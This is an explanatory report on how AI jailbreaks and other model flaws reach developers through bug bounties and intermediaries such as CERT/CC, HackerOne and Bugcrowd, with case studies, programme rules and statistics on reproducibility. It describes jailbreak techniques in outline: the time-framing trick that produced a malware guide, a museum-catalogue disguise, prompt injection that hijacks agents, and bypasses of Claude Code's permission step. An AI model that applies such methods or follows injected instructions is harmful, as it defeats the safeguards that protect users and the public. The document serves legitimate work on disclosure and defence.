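# Third-party intermediaries in bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure for AI models

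## What is a third-party intermediary in AI flaw reporting?

A third-party intermediary in AI flaw reporting is an organisation that acts as a go-between for people who find flaws in an AI model and the model's developer. It may receive reports, check them, pay for them, pass them to others whose systems have the same flaw, or settle disputes about them. Software security has relied on such organisations for decades. AI developers have adopted much of this arrangement, although a flaw in a trained model differs in several ways from a bug in a program.

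David Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, needed a third-party intermediary to report a flaw in ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise online, he was studying how the chatbot makes decisions in November 2024 when he noticed that it could not tell what year it was. A user could set a conversation in the past, keep it there, and steer it towards subjects that the model should refuse. Journalists at the news site BleepingComputer tried this and got a step-by-step malware guide, written for a mathematician in 1789 with access to modern technology.

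Kuszmar tried to report the jailbreak to OpenAI, which referred him to Bugcrowd, the company that hosts its bug bounty programme. Bugcrowd was unlikely to help, because OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks from the programme when it opened in April 2023, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*. The FBI and other US authorities showed no interest, and a second attempt to reach OpenAI, made with BleepingComputer, also failed. He then went to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that relays security reports to the companies concerned, and CERT/CC succeeded in reaching OpenAI.

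According to *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and went public on 30 January 2025. CERT/CC had also tested the bypass itself. ChatGPT removed the prompt with a message that it violated usage policies, then answered it anyway, several times in a row. CERT/CC recorded that OpenAI had mitigated the problem, but heise online noted that BleepingComputer could still make the method work with a few small changes. The intermediary clearly got the report heard, but it is harder to tell how far it got the model repaired.

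### The vocabulary

Kuszmar was the finder in this case, and OpenAI was the developer. The trick was a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most such requests.

Jailbreaks are one kind of flaw. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied safety or security policy, which is close to the definition in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has defined for the model. Under the narrower definition, the less a developer specifies, the fewer behaviours count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues noted that Mistral's sparse documentation gave finders much less to report against than Meta's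 extensive documentation for Llama 2. The rest of this report uses the broader definition, which also covers implied policies.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, but many flaws cause harm without an attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of lawyers who harmed their clients and the court by filing briefs that cited cases a language model had made up.

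A bug bounty programme pays for valid reports. A vulnerability disclosure programme offers a channel and rules for reports but no payment. Most bounty programmes add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban finders who test in good faith and follow the rules. Whoever receives the reports has to triage them, which means checking, reproducing and ranking them and removing duplicates.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports a flaw to those who can fix it, then tells the public on an agreed date. The period of secrecy in between is called the embargo. Google researchers discovered the "divergence attack", which made ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. In Kuszmar's case, publication came 45 days after CERT/CC notified OpenAI.

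### From software security to AI

Software companies offered rewards for bug reports long before intermediaries existed to handle them. In 1983 Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, and in 1995 Netscape opened a bounty programme for a test version of its browser. In both cases, people reported bugs directly to the company, so the arrangement depended on the company wanting to hear about them.

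Intermediaries emerged to handle cases where reporting flaws directly to software companies went wrong. CERT/CC, which dates from 1988, became the model for coordination among several companies, and its staff wrote the guide that much of the security world follows. In 2005 TippingPoint, a division of the network company 3Com, started the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from independent researchers and reports them to the software's maker before making them public. It was created for researchers who avoided software companies because they had little to gain and worried about their safety and about confidentiality.

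HackerOne began with a problem much like Kuszmar's. In 2011 two Dutch hackers, Jobert Abma and Michiel Prins, looked for security holes at 100 well-known technology companies, found them at every one, and wrote to the companies. Many ignored the warnings. Facebook's warning reached its head of product security, Alex Rice, who founded HackerOne with Abma, Prins and Merijn Terheggen in 2012. Bugcrowd started in Sydney the same year. Both companies run reporting and bounty programmes for other firms. Lawmakers have since made part of the practice compulsory. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for instance, requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure.

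These institutions are available for AI flaws, but AI researchers are not in the habit of using them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, and found that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know which channels existed or which applied to their finding. AI researchers were also less aware of coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts were. Many jailbreaks are posted on social media instead of being reported through these channels.

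### Five kinds of intermediary

A hosted platform runs a developer's programme for a fee and under the developer's rules, as Bugcrowd does for OpenAI and HackerOne for Anthropic. An independent buyer pays finders from its own funds and then informs the developer. The Zero Day Initiative has long done this for software, and Mozilla's 0DIN runs a bounty programme for generative AI. A coordinator, usually a public or non-profit body, relays reports among the affected parties and agrees on timing with them, but pays no bounties.

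A routing service converts one report into a standard format and sends it to the recipients the finder selects. FLARE-AI, the open-source system that Longpre and colleagues built, works this way and stores nothing by default. An independent judge is a person or panel outside the developer that decides whether a report is valid and what reward it earns.

For AI models, the independent judge is still largely a proposal. The closest thing to a trial was in August 2024 at the DEF CON hacking conference, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Longpre and colleagues described the event as having an independent panel for disputes. The account by McGregor and colleagues, who helped run the event, suggests the panel was not independent, because the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Ombudspeople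 helped participants argue their case to the judges.

A clearer example from software is MITRE, the non-profit that manages the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE hears appeals when a finder and a software maker disagree about an entry, but it doesn't award money.

| Kind | Example | Who pays it | Who sets its rules | Who decides on validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted platform | Bugcrowd, for OpenAI | The developer | The developer | The developer, after triage by the platform |
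| Independent buyer | Zero Day Initiative | Its owner, the security company Trend Micro | The buyer | The buyer, in choosing what to purchase |
| Coordinator | CERT/CC | The US government; its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsors the notes | The coordinator | The coordinator for what it publishes, each developer for what it fixes |
| Routing service | FLARE-AI | Its builders, mostly university researchers | The builders, while the finder picks recipients | Each recipient |
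| Independent judge | MITRE, in disputes over CVE entries | The US government, through a federally funded research centre | The CVE programme | The judge, on appeal |

Some organisations fit more than one row. HackerOne offers mediation and Bugcrowd has an appeals process, so both do a little judging as well as hosting. 0DIN pays finders and also coordinates with affected developers.

### Why a model is not like other software

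A conventional program either contains a given bug or it doesn't, but models behave probabilistically, and everyone expects them to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues compared flaws in models to errors in a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is nearly useless, and even thousands of such emails might change little, but a simple recipe for getting past the filter is useful. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable even once. For cases in between, somebody has to judge whether the finder has shown a pattern or picked out a few unlucky samples.

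This makes triage labour-intensive. McGregor and colleagues compared reviewing each of the 200 reports at DEF CON to a small peer review. They most often rejected a report because it showed one more instance of a known kind of failure without showing anything systematic. The organisers logged every prompt and output so that participants could not submit the model's failures and leave out its successes.

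Fixing an AI model also differs from fixing ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct the faulty lines. A model may have no such lines, so the developer may have to retrain it, change its design or narrow its stated purpose. Sometimes the cause is in the system around the model. While processing reports at DEF CON, the judges discovered that WildGuard, a separate model that screened OLMo's conversations for harmful content, was set to ask OLMo to refuse when it should have inserted a guaranteed refusal. The error made jailbreaks easier than the organisers had expected, and participants could not see it.

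Most people use commercial models through a website or an interface that does not reveal which version is running. Once the developer changes something, an outsider may be unable to reproduce the original flaw, and later training can bring it back. An intermediary that closes a case after one successful test knows only that the flaw was absent that day. Cattell and colleagues therefore wanted the evidence for accepted reports to be kept and rerun periodically.

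A flaw report can itself be dangerous. The natural way to prove a jailbreak is to include the prompt and the forbidden answer, which might be instructions for making a weapon. Exploit code for ordinary software is also dangerous, but it often takes some skill to use, while a jailbreak prompt may only need to be pasted in. If a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, even possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Few of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined gave finders any guidance on this. FLARE-AI's form starts with a question about such material and directs those cases to the appropriate authorities.

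Some flaws are transferable, meaning that they also work on rival developers' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described a method, again from Kuszmar, that got past the safeguards of eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, with almost the same wording. DeepSeek replied that it considered this a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. A report sent to only one of these companies would not have reached the others unless that company shared it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that disclosure centres label reports by model and type of harm so that developers and agencies can subscribe to the labels that concern them.

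### What people hope to gain

Much of the interest in intermediaries comes from the hope that they will judge reports more fairly than developers do. A developer that rules on reports about its own model has money and reputation at stake, and if the model is closed, it may hold the only data that could settle the matter. Cattell and colleagues argued that the developer should not have sole authority for this reason. Under their proposal, a finder whose report the developer rejects could appeal to an independent panel. The developer could show the panel confidential data that refutes the report, without a public dispute. If the data did not refute it, the panel would recognise the flaw and the developer would have to start work on a remedy.

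Such rulings involve discretion. The judges at DEF CON found that whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user had asked, and that some material is illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another.

The other hope is that an intermediary can limit abuse of rewards. When flaws earn money, people may invent them, submit many variations of an old one, or plant one in a system in order to report it. McGregor and colleagues saw a mild version of this at DEF CON. On the first day, they introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts alongside a $500 bounty for evidence of systematic failure. They received so many individual jailbreaks that they stopped paying for them by the end of the day. Spot checks also found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data.

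One recommendation for any larger programme is a reputation system like Bugcrowd's, which filters submissions by the finder's past success on the platform. A platform that serves many developers has a finder's record with all of them, which might help it identify people who fabricate or mass-produce reports sooner than a single developer could.

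## How do AI developers use intermediaries today?

Most AI companies that pay for flaw reports hire a hosted platform to receive them. The developer still decides which flaws qualify, whether a report is valid, how much to pay and when the finder may publish. The large developers generally exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for a narrow class of jailbreaks, but only in programmes that finders must apply to join.

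### What vendors offered in 2025

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports. The University of Edinburgh researchers presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine AI-related categories. The sample includes makers of large models, firms that build applications with generative AI, and sellers of machine-learning tools.

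The researchers looked for each vendor's policies on the big bounty platforms, on the company's website and in its security.txt file, a standard place to post instructions for reporting vulnerabilities. They found 168 policies, some of them little more than an email address. Their data end in August 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their programmes since.

Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reports. About 16% ran a vulnerability disclosure programme and 40% ran a bug bounty. Among the roughly 105 vendors with a bounty, 35 ran it themselves, which was more common among larger companies, and 10 kept it private, open only to invited researchers. That leaves about 60 with a public bounty on a platform. Only 8% of the companies that make models had no channel.

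Even where a channel existed, finders often could not tell whether it was open to AI flaws. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Piao and colleagues went through those 48 policies and counted how often vendors explicitly accepted or excluded each kind of flaw. Some of their counts were:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
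| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Model extraction means stealing a model, or copying it by studying its answers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. The percentages are based on only 14 mentions of prompt injection and 11 of jailbreaks, so a few policy changes could shift them considerably.

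Vendors readily accepted flaws that they could describe as ordinary security breaches, such as one customer reading another's data, whether the attacker used a database query or a prompt. They were much less willing to accept flaws in what a model says. Eight vendors excluded AI flaws without a demonstrable impact, seven considered the behaviour normal for a model, and five objected that nobody could reproduce the results consistently. OpenAI argued that model security issues are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. These reasons have some merit, but a narrow scope also saves developers money and embarrassment.

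Many publicly reported incidents nevertheless involve harmful content. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 reported incidents involving the same vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage and probably misses security flaws that companies fix quietly, so the true share of incidents involving harmful content may be lower.

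Hosted platforms can do little when a vendor's policy has a narrow scope. The study found 49 vendors with hosted programmes whose policies did not mention AI. HackerOne and Bugcrowd had added AI categories to their submission forms, using a list of common risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation. A finder could therefore report an AI flaw to any of these vendors, but could not be sure the vendor would accept it.

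Only 33 bounties published information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most conventional vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one.

AI flaws have since become a more common part of the platforms' work. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* (November 2026), Kara Sprague of HackerOne said that the number of programmes with AI systems in scope had doubled in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222%. These are HackerOne's own figures, and she gave no absolute numbers, so AI flaws could still be a small share of its business. A company can also put its chatbot in scope but exclude jailbreaks.

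### Anthropic and HackerOne

Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne to new reports on 7 May and directed finders to its public bug bounty on the same platform. The bounty covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code.

HackerOne's role in Anthropic's program is largely administrative. Finders submit reports through HackerOne's site, follow its disclosure guidelines and open test accounts with an email address it provides. They also attach their HackerOne username to the requests they send to Anthropic's systems, which helps Anthropic investigate and confirm their reports.

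Under the bounty's rules, Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. It also judges whether the finder acted in good faith, and its safe harbour covers only finders who did. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for a decision or a fix. When several people report the same flaw, only the first reproducible report earns a reward. Several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single bounty. If another company makes the fix and Anthropic only coordinates it, the finder may get $100.

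Anthropic says it supports finders' right to publish, but it asks them not to tell anyone about a vulnerability until it has given written confirmation. Its policy sets no deadline for giving it. Finders can still report similar flaws to other companies.

This programme excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email. A finder who wants to earn money from a jailbreak has to join a separate programme. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), finders apply to Anthropic, which reviews applications and sends invitations through HackerOne. Participants get free access to a test version with the same model and safeguards as Anthropic's most advanced product.

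Participants try to defeat the Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' questions and Claude's answers. Anthropic gives participants a set of harmful questions about biology and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers. It grades the answers with an internal rubric and pays more for greater detail and accuracy. Anthropic also hopes to learn whether its monitoring detects the attacks, and to offer one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

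Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but they may not describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak of this kind still works, but the agreement also means that outsiders depend on Anthropic to learn the results.

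In August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks, extending its existing work with HackerOne, and gave participants access to safeguards it had not yet deployed. Anthropic later described a two-month test in which prototype classifiers guarded its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. According to MSPowerUser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*, they could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

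Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten questions, and nobody found one that did. A method that worked on nine of the ten would not have counted, so the result does not rule out serious partial leaks. When Anthropic opened a later version to the public in February 2025, four people got past every level of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

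The maximum reward has risen with each round. It was $25,000 in spring 2025, when Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers from the earlier round to attack an unreleased system. The increases might mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that Anthropic wants more people to try.

### OpenAI and Bugcrowd

OpenAI has a Security Bug Bounty, a Safety Bug Bounty and private campaigns on biological risk. Bugcrowd hosts the security and safety programmes, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI offers $25,000 bounty for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 bio safeguards*.

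OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that could cause real harm even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Many of these concern agents, AI products that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. For example, OpenAI accepts reports showing that an attacker's text can hijack somebody's agent and make it leak private data, if the attack works at least half the time. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans.

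Bugcrowd hosts the programme, but OpenAI's safety and security teams triage the submissions, so finders depend on OpenAI's staff to decide whether a flaw is real. These teams can also move a report between the safety and security bounties.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reported that, to qualify, a flaw must also come from the design or implementation of an active product and have clear steps to fix it. OpenAI said it wants to reward bug fixes and cannot reward requests for general product improvements. Requiring clear steps to fix a flaw could exclude many flaws in trained models, which may have no clear fix.

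Jailbreaks are still out of scope, so David Kuszmar would face much the same problem with his time-travel jailbreak today. His best chance might be an exception that lets OpenAI reward other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in its private campaigns and chooses the participants itself. In July, OpenAI (2025) opened applications for a campaign on ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. In August, OpenAI (2025) made the same offer for GPT-5, with a non-disclosure agreement that covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

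In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000, for a prompt that bypassed the safeguards on five questions in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI later doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-5.6, and planned to keep only GPT-5.6 in scope after 27 July.

The original terms of these campaigns promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed. Anyone who later found a different universal jailbreak might receive a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, whereas Anthropic offers a reward for each new one. Promising payment only to the winner limits the developer's costs but gives everyone else less reason to report what they found.

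The security bounty can pay much more. OpenAI raised its rates on 2 November 2026, and exceptional findings can now earn up to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The base reward is up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI then multiplies it by bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gave a factor of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. There is also a loyalty bonus, which works out at another 1.15 at the highest level:

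$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* noted that this total is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid it to anyone. OpenAI's other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Its reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, a $30,000 base plus the same three bonuses. Actual payments can be far lower. Punto Informatico reported that researchers at Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a vulnerability that let them read private chats.

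OpenAI will apply the new rates to reports it has received but not yet paid for, and will top up rewards from the 30 days before the announcement. At the new rates, the best security finding could earn more than three times as much as a universal jailbreak of the biological safeguards.

### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft run their own bounty programmes, so finders report to them directly. Google began paying for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google received over 140 reports in the first year and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's wider bounty programme. These figures are two years old.

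Google also explained why it excluded jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to assess the harm to anyone else. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. There may also be infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be infeasible.

A hosted platform would face the same difficulties. Anthropic and OpenAI have made them more manageable by narrowing what they reward. They use a fixed list of forbidden questions, so a judge can count how many a jailbreak gets the model to answer, and they reward only universal methods, which excludes most minor variations. Someone still has to decide whether a method is new.

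Google planned to give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify them and recognise duplicates. The Google policy that Piao and colleagues examined in 2025 still excluded jailbreaks. A finder whose jailbreak is neither universal nor related to biology is therefore unlikely to be paid by these developers, and may do better with an independent buyer such as Mozilla's 0DIN.

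Google is more permissive than Anthropic about publication. Finders must give Google time to fix a flaw if they want a reward, but Google does not try to control which flaws they disclose or how. Its motto is "we buy bugs, not silence", and its staff comment on draft disclosures that finders share with them. Anthropic uses an intermediary and Google does not, so having one evidently does not determine how freely finders can publish.

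Microsoft made more AI-related changes to its policy than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues followed, mostly to its reward criteria and prices. It publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws and describes the kinds it accepts, such as an input that reliably makes a model give a highly unexpected output. In 2023, Microsoft and Google became the first vendors to state that model extraction was in scope. ITPro has since reported that Microsoft was expanding its bounty to all its products and to third-party code.

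### When the developer is the finder

AI developers also use intermediaries to report flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's Claude models find vulnerabilities in this software, and Anthropic then has to get the maintainers to respond. Anthropic will shorten its disclosure embargo from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and to 45 for all others, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November.

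The new limits apply to vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported that Anthropic will aim to bring in an external coordinator if a maintainer has not replied after 15 days. Anthropic previously waited 30 days. Kuszmar also turned to CERT/CC because of a lack of response.

Anthropic argues that long embargoes have become riskier because, if one model can find a bug, it is increasingly likely that another can too. The same could be true of flaws in Anthropic's own products. However, the new deadlines do not generally apply to reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic, and they still need its written confirmation before publishing.

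## What happens to a report between the finder and the developer?

On a hosted platform, a report typically goes through the eleven steps in the table below. The platform's staff can handle most of the early steps alone. For later steps, they need information that only the developer has, such as the model's exact version, its logs and its system prompt (the hidden instructions that the developer places before every conversation).

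In an invented example, Mara discovers that a chatbot answers chemistry questions it should refuse if she presents them as entries in a museum catalogue. The chatbot's developer runs a jailbreak bounty on a hosted platform, with a list of ten forbidden questions like those Anthropic and OpenAI use. Mara's prompt gets answers to seven of the questions, and it works about 60% of the time on those seven.

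| Step | What the platform can decide alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Whether the form is complete | A list of the details that engineers need |
| Identity check | Whether the finder is who she claims to be | A decision on who may join a restricted programme |
| Scope check | Clear cases under the written rules | Rulings on borderline cases |
| Duplicate search | Whether the platform holds a similar report | Flaws the developer already knows about |
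| Reproduction | Whether the prompt works on the public product | The same version and system prompt, and the logs |
| Severity rating | A provisional rating | Who uses the product, and what harm the answers could do |
| Hand-over | Whether the report is ready to pass on | Staff to receive it |
| Reward | A recommendation | The decision and the money |
| Repair | Nothing | The repair itself |
| Retest | Whether the original prompt still works | Notice of what changed, and access to the new version |
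| Publication | Little, beyond advising the finder | Consent, under most programme rules |

### Submission, identity and scope

Mara first fills in a form. Longpre and colleagues counted 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Developers told them that a useful report gives the model, its version, the finder's location and how she accessed the model, for instance through a website or another company's product. Of these details, most forms ask only for the model's name.

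*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, an article on a personal software blog, recommends that finders also report the model's settings, their success rate over at least 20 attempts, and a transcript of one full success. Mara would then write "12 successes in 20 attempts", which the platform's staff can test.

Under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), each report gets a reference number so that both sides can track it. The NCSC also advises organisations to accept anonymous reports, but only 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed anonymity. Anonymity is especially awkward for a bounty programme, which has to pay someone. Anthropic, for example, bars people who are on sanctions lists or live in countries under US sanctions. A platform can check Mara's identity without the developer's help, but the developer usually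 decides whether to admit her to a jailbreak programme.

The scope check is easy if the rules are clear. YesWeHack's *Testing AI-powered systems at scale via Bug Bounty, part 2* (2026), an article by a European bounty platform, recommends that the rules distinguish qualifying vulnerabilities from known limitations of the model. In Mara's case, the list of ten questions answers most of the scope question. If her prompt had worked only on a similar question that was not on the list, the platform would have had to ask the developer whether it was in scope.

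### When two jailbreaks count as one

The platform then looks for earlier reports of the same flaw. According to *We’re Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program*, HackerOne's AI tool flags possible duplicates across programmes and estimates how likely a report is to be valid. However, the platform can't search the flaws that a developer has found itself or already plans to fix.

Anthropic's public bounty, for example, accepts reports about Claude Code, a coding tool that asks users for permission before it runs commands. Anthropic is working on a broad fix for bypasses of this permission step. It still welcomes reports of new bypasses, but will probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covers them. A finder can therefore lose a reward because of a fix that does not exist yet, and the platform cannot check whether that fix would have covered her finding.

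Two reports about ordinary software are duplicates if they trace back to the same mistake in the code, but a jailbreak may not trace back to any particular mistake. Suppose that a week before Mara's report, another finder, Tom, reported a prompt that disguised the same questions as labels for a school exhibition. If the platform compares the wording, Mara's report counts as new, but so would any paraphrase of her prompt. If it compares the technique, the answer depends on how broadly someone describes that technique. "Hiding a question in a museum text" covers both prompts, while "pretending that the request is harmless" also covers many other jailbreaks.

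A more practical test is whether one repair stops both prompts. This resembles Anthropic's rule that several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one bounty. But the developer may not know the answer until after the repair, and a very broad filter can make many separate discoveries count as one. Anthropic's jailbreak programme promises money for each "novel, universal" jailbreak, and its published rules define "universal" but not "novel".

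*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* suggests paying five to ten times as much for a new class of attack as for a new use of a known pattern, and still paying something for rediscoveries. Mara would then lose only part of her reward if the judge got it wrong. But paying for rediscoveries encourages people to mass-produce variations.

### Reproducing behaviour that varies

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If Mara's prompt works 60% of the time on a given question and the platform tries it once, the platform has a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

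OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty deals with this by requiring agent hijacks to work at least 50% of the time. The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, but suppose Mara's developer applies the same rule to them. The announcement of the rule doesn't specify a number of trials, so suppose also that the platform tries the prompt ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times.

If the prompt's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n trials is

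P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. Mara's prompt fails the check if it works four times or fewer. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 successes are

0.0001 + 0.0016 + 0.0106 + 0.0425 + 0.1115 ≈ 0.166

so the platform would wrongly reject her report about 17% of the time. The check also makes the opposite mistake. A prompt that works only 30% of the time passes about 15% of the time. More trials reduce both errors:

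| True success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 | Chance of at least 25 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 94% |
| 50% | 62% | 56% |
| 30% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 8% | less than 0.1% | practically zero |

Even many trials don't help much with a prompt that is exactly on the threshold. Fifty trials per question are also a lot of work if a person has to read the answers. Mara's ten questions would produce 500 answers, and someone who knows chemistry would have to decide whether each is correct and detailed enough to count.

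The arithmetic holds only if the platform tests what Mara tested. Her earlier messages might have influenced the chatbot, for example. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) avoided this problem by requiring jailbreaks to work from a clean chat. The developer may also have updated the model since Mara's tests, in which case the platform's failure to reproduce the jailbreak is no evidence against her. The developer can look up her original conversation in its logs, which the platform normally can't see.

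Critics object that a 50% threshold excludes rare but grave failures. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls OpenAI's threshold far too high because a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* gives the example of an agent that handles a million tool calls a day, falls for a malicious instruction 8% of the time, and so makes 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day. That figure unrealistically assumes that every call contains the attack. But an attacker who can try 20 times has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the same flaw would almost never pass the ten-trial check.

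Even rarer flaws are hard to see at all. If a flaw works once in 100 tries, the chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − 0.99^n. For a 95% chance, n has to be at least

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

or 299 trials.

The reply to the critics is that a developer can't act on a flaw it can't repeat. Engineers need to see the failure to investigate it, and they can't tell whether a repair worked unless they know how often the failure happened before. An exploit that worked once could also be a fluke. OpenAI's rules, as the Forum post quotes them, do allow high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the finder shows that the result was not a one-off, though it is unclear how this fits with the 50% rule.

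The reply justifies asking for a measured success rate, but not setting the minimum at 50%. If a finder reports 12 successes in 50 attempts, the true rate is probably between 14% and 37%, and the platform can run another 50 trials to check the result. Such a flaw is repeatable even though most attempts fail. A programme could therefore accept lower rates for more serious harms, as long as the finder has run enough trials to estimate the rate.

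### How severe is a jailbreak?

Security teams rate ordinary vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but the AI industry has no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks. Mozilla's 0DIN, the independent buyer, has published its own formula in 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. It gives a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

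BV is the share of tested developers with affected models, and BM is the share of tested models that are affected. RT (retargetability) is the share of forbidden subjects on which the method works, and FD (fidelity) is the average quality of the answers.

Suppose Mara's method affects one developer out of five and two models out of ten, and works on four of five subjects with an average quality of 75%. Its score is

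10 × (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.75) = 5.45

If the method worked across all five developers and all ten models, the score would rise to 8.65. A platform that handles Mara's report for a single developer may not have permission to test the other developers' models, so it can't calculate this part of the score. The formula also has no separate term for how often the method works.

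Anthropic has published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it.

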